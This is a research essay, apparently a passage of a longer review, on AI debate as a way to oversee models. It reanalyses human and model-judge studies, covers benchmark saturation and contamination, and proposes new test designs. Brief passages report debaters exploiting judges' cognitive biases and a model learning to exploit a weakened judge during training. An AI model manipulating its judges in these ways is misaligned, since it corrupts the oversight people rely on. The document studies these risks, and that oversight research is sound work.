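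Judge selection also weakens the comparison with consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a better group and had more practice. Starting accuracy was only about two points higher in the debate sessions, but thoughtful judges may also benefit more from hearing arguments, so selection could explain part of debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy.

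### Corrections and overturned answers

The published percentages from both studies are detailed enough to work out how many answers changed in each direction.

| Claims and protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | +16.3 points |
| Science, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | −2.5 points |
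| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | +6.9 points |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | −1.3 points |

In both studies, people corrected their errors about as often after talking to a single consultant as after reading a debate. Debate did better overall because far fewer people switched away from right answers. Someone in a debate always defends the right answer, but a judge who starts with that answer and talks to a consultant arguing for a wrong one hears no defense of it.

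Some of this difference comes from the baseline, since an open consultant that was usually right would overturn fewer right answers.

Confirming a judge's right answer leaves accuracy unchanged but should make the judge more confident. Confidence helps an overseer only if it is higher when the judge is right. Among Carro and colleagues' judges, average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100 with debate and from 57 to 73 with consultancy, although accuracy did not improve with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, for which lower is better. It improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

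The debaters in these sessions did not know the judge's beliefs and were not instructed to exploit them. Debaters who try to exploit a judge's cognitive biases may have more success. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports on debates in which one side built its argument around such a bias. Judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 responses (62%).

### Models that already know most of the answers

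Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to model judges. Each model read every debate twice, the second time with the arguments in reverse order, so the counts below cover about 100 claims.

| Judge | Right before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 | 91.3% |
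| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 | 90.4% |

Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's fall comes close (p = .068).

Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 10.5% of its right answers, the same rate as the people who read the debates. It corrected a smaller share of its errors than they did (18% compared with 35%), but most of the difference in how the debates affected accuracy comes from the judges' starting accuracy. If a judge started at 85% and changed its answers at the people's rates, its accuracy would fall to about 81%. This calculation is rough because the people's rates rest on small numbers, including just four overturned answers. Still, it suggests that the distinction in the paper's title is misplaced, since people who had known as much as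 Claude Sonnet 4 might also have lost accuracy.

A judge that starts at 85% can still gain, as GPT-5.2 did, if it almost never gives up a right answer. GPT-5.2's 13 corrections could come from as few as seven claims, so they are limited evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to benefit, much as Gemini Pro 1.5 lost accuracy when judging its own debates. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.2 well, since it is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 but still gained.

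The wording of the second question may have contributed to the losses. Before the debate, the researchers asked the judge which statement was correct. Afterwards, they repeated the judge's earlier answer in the prompt and told it to decide only from that belief and the arguments, not from general knowledge. A model that followed this instruction would set aside the knowledge that had made it right before the debate. The researchers did not test a version without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

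Rahman and colleagues also used model judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates. When it played one of the human judges, with that person's background and beliefs, and the debaters knew about this persona, it was right 78.5% of the time. They conclude that judges with personas could provide more reliable oversight than people, who scored 70.1%. But the comparison doesn't include how accurate the judges with personas were before the debates, so they may have done better because of the debates or because they were better at the questions from the start.

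### Small models and models told to believe something false

Carro and colleagues tested three small open models, and all three became less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, though only Gemma's fall is statistically significant. If knowing the answers were the only obstacle, weaker models should have gained more, because they have more errors to correct.

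Much of this loss came from a preference for whichever argument appeared first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%, and their average is close to what a judge would score by always choosing the first speaker. Claude Sonnet 4 had no significant order preference. An earlier paper from the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), found that judges favoured the second speaker when debaters wrote in turn, so the direction of the bias also depends on the format and the judge. The small models did badly because they could not weigh two arguments, regardless of how much science they knew.

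The researchers also tried to make capable models start out wrong. They told each judge that it held a certain broader belief and should answer from that point of view. The belief was true in half the runs and false in the rest. Judges assigned a false belief began with very few right answers.

| Judge told to hold a false belief | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
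| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |

These judges had more errors to correct than the people with false beliefs, but none improved as much as those people. GPT-5.2 had corrected 13 of its 30 errors when it had no assigned belief, but it became less accurate when it had one. At first sight, this suggests that models resist correction.

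A model that knows Concorde flew but is instructed to believe otherwise differs from a person who has never heard of Concorde. The judge had instructions to answer from its assigned belief throughout, but also to revise that belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have found these instructions contradictory, so a judge that kept its belief may have been following the prompt rather than failing to follow the argument.

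None of these conditions includes a capable model that doesn't know the answer. The QuALITY experiments do, because GPT-4-Turbo could not read the story. Debate made it much more accurate there, so a model judge can evidently learn from a debate. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds.

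## What becomes of these tests once models can answer the questions

A fixed set of questions gets easier with each generation of models, so the difference between what debaters know and what a judge knows keeps changing. When GPQA appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 answered fewer than 40% of its questions correctly. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96% (about eight mistakes) on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that developers often use to report scores.

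GPQA can still be used to test debate as long as the judge can't answer the questions. Khan and colleagues got no useful results from it because their debaters knew too little science, but debaters that score 96% don't have that problem.

### Who knows the answers

A question set can go through three stages. At first, neither the debaters nor the judge knows the answers, as with GPT-4 on GPQA in 2023, and the debaters can only bluff. Later, the debaters know the answers and the judge doesn't, which is the capability gap researchers hoped GPQA would provide. Finally, the judge knows them too and has little to learn from a debate.

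Published GPQA scores are for four options, while most debates offer two, so the scores need converting before anyone can tell how much room a debate has. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its four-option accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

k = (4a − 1) ÷ 3

two-option accuracy = (1 + k) ÷ 2

A model that scores 40% can answer 20% of the questions without guessing and would get 60% right with two options. A model that scores 96% can answer about 95% without guessing and would get about 97% right with two options.

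If debaters can pass on only what they already know, a debate can raise the judge's accuracy by at most the difference between the debaters' two-option accuracy and the judge's. The table shows this limit for several pairings, using the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra for the debaters and invented scores for the judges, although 40% is roughly GPT-4's score.

| Debaters, four options | Judge, four options | Debaters, two options | Judge, two options | Most a debate could add |
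|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 60% | 53% | 7 points |
| 96% | 40% | 97% | 60% | 37 points |
| 96% | 70% | 97% | 80% | 17 points |
| 96% | 90% | 97% | 93% | 4 points |

Better models therefore widened the gap on GPQA before they began to close it. The set would be far more useful today than it was in 2023 if the judge were at GPT-4's old level. If the judge is only a little weaker than the debaters, the set is about as unhelpful as it was then, and the risk is greater, because a judge that is already right on 93% of the questions could be misled on any of those but corrected on only the other 7%.

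The conversion is approximate because a model that can rule out two options without knowing the answer does better than a pure guesser, and one that picks a tempting wrong option does worse. The ceiling is also approximate, because debaters who have to defend an answer might work out something they didn't know at the start, as debate's inventors hoped.

Judges have been catching up with debaters. By 2026, Elasky and colleagues counted graduate-level science among the subjects in which both open-weight and leading commercial models succeed. Many of the weak judges in debate experiments are open-weight models. An experimenter can still find a model that does badly on GPQA, but can't assume that any small model will.

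The state of a question set also depends on who is judging. Carro and colleagues wrote their claims about little-known technology from scratch, so no model had seen them as test questions. Most of the people they tested did not know the answers, but the stronger model judges mostly did. Writing new questions about old knowledge keeps the answer key out of the training data, but a judge with broad knowledge can still know the answers.

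### Measuring small gains

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a judge that is right 90% of the time on 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues used for each task, it is about 2.7 points. That is as large as many of the effects researchers are looking for, such as the gain of about two points from debate in Google DeepMind's training study.

With 128 questions, the standard error of a judge's accuracy is smaller at 90% than at 50%, where it would be 4.4 points. But the possible gain shrinks much faster, from 50 points to ten. If one group of 128 questions gets a debate and another group of the same size doesn't, a judge that starts at 90% has to improve by about six points, eliminating well over half of its errors, before the difference is significant at the 5% level.

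Paired comparisons, in which the judge answers the same questions with and without a debate, do better because questions on which the verdict stays the same no longer add noise. Kenton and colleagues' permutation test works this way. A judge with 90% accuracy gets about 13 of 128 questions wrong. If debate corrects six of those answers and turns no right answers wrong, a test that counts the changes in each direction gives a significant result (p = 0.03), even though accuracy rises by less than five percentage points. If debate turns one right answer wrong, it has to correct eight wrong ones for the result to be significant.

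Detecting smaller effects takes far more questions. Suppose debate corrects 3% of all answers and makes 1% wrong that were right, a gain of two points. A paired experiment would need nearly 800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain, but the main GPQA set has only 448. Asking the judge each question many times averages out the randomness in its replies but doesn't add new questions.

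Errors in the answer key also begin to matter. In the human debates on QuALITY, the debaters thought the official answer was more wrong than right about 3% of the time. If GPQA Diamond had the same error rate, about six of its official answers would be wrong, almost as many as the eight questions that GPT-6 Astra missed. GPQA's actual rate may well be different, but when models miss so few questions, an experimenter has to check by hand whether a debate that seemed to mislead the judge in fact led it to the correct answer.

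Even when the judge knows nothing, highly accurate debaters cause another difficulty, because they make too few mistakes to test whether a judge can catch them. In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy, the consultant chose the wrong answer on 16% of closed questions, or about 20 out of 128. A consultant that is right 97% of the time would get only three or four wrong. Assigned debate avoids this shortage by telling one side to defend the wrong answer. The judge then faces a model that would probably have chosen the other answer, which isn't the same test as facing one that chose the wrong answer by mistake.

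### Stories that the judge may remember

QuALITY differs because the experimenter can still withhold the story from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* still used it for debates in late 2025, hiding the text from a model judge. Michael and colleagues warned that a model judge may have memorized the story.

The most useful figures on this come from *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024). Yang, Band and colleagues wanted to teach a model the contents of a small collection of documents, so they needed documents that models didn't already know. They chose 265 QuALITY articles and stories and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,609 questions about them. Many QuALITY questions make no sense on their own ("What does the author think about..."), so they added the text's title and author to each question.

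| Model | Four options, no text | Converted to two options | Four options, with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 63% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 68% | 86.1% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the collection was obscure enough for their purposes because both models did much better with the text. For debate, it also matters how far a model scores above guessing, and GPT-4's 51% is about twice the 25% that guessing would give.

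Some of that comes from the wording of the questions. Khan and colleagues' human judges had not read the stories and still got 60% right with two options. Llama 3 8B, a small model that Yang and colleagues tested, scored 39.5% without the text, which converts to the same 60% with two options. GPT-4's extra eight points could come from memory or from better guessing.

These figures look much worse for QuALITY than the one Khan and colleagues reported. Their GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 48% without the story, 20 points below the converted figure for GPT-4. With the story, the conversion predicts 91%, close to the 92.5% that Khan and colleagues measured, so the discrepancy arises only when the model lacks the text. The debate studies kept only the harder questions about fiction and paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one, and either choice would hurt a model that relies on clues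 in the wording. But Yang and colleagues also gave the model the story's title, which may help it recall something that the question alone does not.

If the title explains part of the difference, the usual check for contamination can miss some of it. The unaided condition gives the judge only a question and two options, whereas a debate also gives it characters' names, scenes and exact quotations. A judge that recalls nothing from the question might recognise the story from a quoted line. A stricter baseline would give the judge the title, the author and a few quotations irrelevant to the answer, to test whether it still has to guess. The results above date from 2024, so anyone using a newer judge has to measure its unaided accuracy again.

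A model trained on the stories can't necessarily answer questions about them. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on the raw texts, about 1.3 million tokens, it did worse on the questions than before. They then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens of commentary relating the people, places and ideas in each text to one another. After training on this commentary, the model answered 56.2% of the questions correctly without access to the stories during the test, up from 39.5%. Small models seem to need training on the same facts in many different forms, though larger models may learn more from fewer exposures.

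Unfortunately for debate research, a lot of such commentary now exists. Yang and colleagues published theirs, and developers who gather training data from the web could pick it up. Other researchers have adopted the same exercise. *SPA* (2026) trains Llama 3 8B on up to 15 million tokens of synthetic text about QuALITY. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) uses QuALITY to represent knowledge that a model has not seen in pre-training. That use is in tension with the warning from Michael and colleagues, although both could be nearly right if models have seen the stories but learned little from them.

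Contamination doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate, either. Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on the QuALITY texts, then rewarded them for correctly answering questions about those texts. Between 44% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim about the text. Rewarding correct answers also reinforced false claims in the reasoning that led to them. In later multiple-choice tests, the models picked such claims 5.7 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.5 points for false claims about questions outside the training. A judge with similarly unreliable memories of a text could start some debates confident of the wrong answer, while its average accuracy might still look like guessing.

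### Judges who still don't know

People remain the most natural judges for GPQA. Rein and colleagues reported in 2023 that skilled non-experts, mostly specialists in other fields, answered 34% of the questions correctly after half an hour on each with full web access, equivalent to 56% with two options. Better models don't change that score, so such judges would have about 41 points to gain from debaters at GPT-6 Astra's level.

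Even so, no published debate experiment seems to have tested human judges on GPQA. The closest results come from Kenton and colleagues, who used model judges. The human studies of 2025 and 2026 were on other subjects. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* covered COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues covered unfamiliar technology.

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues come closer to GPQA's conditions in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after questioning an OpenAI chat model, which had been right on exactly three of the four when asked directly. The participants knew the model was usually, but not always, right.

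Participants working alone were right 55% of the time, which confirmed that they were non-experts. After consulting the model they reached 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its direct answers. Half of them had also read arguments for both options beforehand. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but the overall difference was not significant. The arguments did seem to help on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

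Judges who don't know the answers can therefore still be found, but as the model improves, it becomes harder for them to do better than simply accepting its answers. The model here was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so participants could have beaten it by catching some of those mistakes. If a model is right 97% of the time, a judge who rejects one in 30 of its right answers loses more than they could gain by catching every error.

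Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. On the MMLU exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people did well partly by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which requires no skill at catching the model's errors. The pattern doesn't prove this, because longer conversations may have been about harder questions. But if they are right, some of the benefit came from people knowing things the model didn't, which happens less with every new model.

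Human judges are also expensive. Recchia and colleagues paid each participant £18.16, or about £3,500 in total for 768 judgements, and detecting a gain of a few points would take more judgements. Some online participants may also look for help elsewhere. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations closely and found that one participant had broken the rules by consulting an outside source. A participant who can paste a GPQA question into a chatbot no longer counts as a non-expert, so these experiments increasingly need in-person supervision.

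The cheaper alternative is to use a weak model as the judge, or to weaken a strong one. A small or old model may lack the scientific knowledge, but it often can't weigh arguments either, like Carro and colleagues' small judges, so its failures show little about debate. Telling a capable model to hold a false belief doesn't remove its knowledge.

Google DeepMind weakened a judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning. This brought it closer to the judge in the 2018 theory, which can follow an argument but can't do the whole computation. However, the model learned to exploit the weakened judge sooner during training, although an extra round of debate compensated for this.

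Researchers can handicap the debaters instead. According to Google DeepMind, Wells and colleagues used mathematics problems on which their model had little room left to improve, either at solving them or at judging solutions. Google DeepMind thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The limit creates mistakes for a judge to catch, but mistakes caused by too little reasoning may be easier to spot than those the model would still make without a limit.

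Google DeepMind considers it natural for developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. If they do, the realistic gap between judge and debaters is one generation, which may now be only a few points on GPQA. Experiments that heavily handicap the judge test a wider gap than developers currently face. This makes sense as preparation for systems far beyond human ability, but the results are less informative about the next model.

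### New texts and harder problems

The obvious way to repair QuALITY is to commission new stories and keep them private. No judge could remember them, and the information gap would be as complete as it was for human judges in 2023. Writing and checking the questions would be slow, since several people have to read every story in full. The new test would still measure only what Michael and colleagues call a "limited notion of expertise gap", in which the debaters' advantage is access to a document.

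Longer material would make these tests more realistic. Any current model can read a 5,000-token story, and Kenton and colleagues found that even a weak judge does better with the text than with a debate about it, so withholding the text is artificial. It would no longer be artificial if there were too much material for any judge to read. Google DeepMind mentions long documents and the records of coding agents' work as material that people will need help overseeing.

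The methods that threaten QuALITY could also produce a new kind of test. An experimenter could train a model on synthetic commentary about private documents, then have two copies of it debate before a copy of the same model that lacks this training. The debaters would know things the judge didn't, but they would have learned them in training and would have no text to quote. This advantage would resemble a stronger model's much more closely than access to a hidden story does, and general progress in models wouldn't remove it.

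So far the knowledge gap between debaters and judge would be fairly narrow. Yang and colleagues' training took Llama 3 8B from about 60% to 71% on the two-option scale, so a debate could add at most 11 points to the judge's accuracy. Atmakuru and Goyal's results suggest that such debaters would also hold false beliefs about the documents. This could be an advantage in a study of unreliable experts, because the judge would face debaters' honest mistakes as well as wrong answers they were assigned to defend.

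Tools that only the debaters have, like the calculator in the experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, could also maintain a gap between debaters and judge, but only on problems that the judge can't solve without them.

Harder problems restore the capability gap directly, but only for a while. Elasky and colleagues chose the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles because most other benchmarks were saturated or unreliably marked, and their debaters solved just over 60% of them. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

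If the debaters score higher, the gap between them and the judges in that experiment grows even wider. But the experiment measured whether a critic could stop the judge from approving wrong answers, and a model that solves 95% of 120 puzzles gives only six wrong answers. That is too few to measure a fall in false approvals like the one Elasky and colleagues found. An older model could propose the answers and a newer one criticise them, but this would test how well a judge can supervise the older model with help from a stronger assistant, which is a different and probably easier problem.

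Choosing much harder problems has the opposite risk, that the debaters can't solve them either, as with GPQA in 2023. Google DeepMind avoided both extremes with private mathematics problems that its model had not yet mastered but could learn to solve. Other researchers can't check results on a private set, but they can look for the same conditions by publishing the debaters' and the judge's unaided scores for each pairing, as Elasky and colleagues do. They can also select the questions that the debaters get right and the judge gets wrong. They then need to measure the judge's unaided accuracy on those questions again, because a judge that guessed wrong the first time will guess right on some of them the second time.

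All these replacements still need an answer key, and models are improving fastest on tasks that have a reliable one. Elasky and colleagues name creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as areas where progress is slower because answers are harder to verify. A debate study in those areas would have to return to the sandwiching design, with the work marked by specialists who know more than the debaters.
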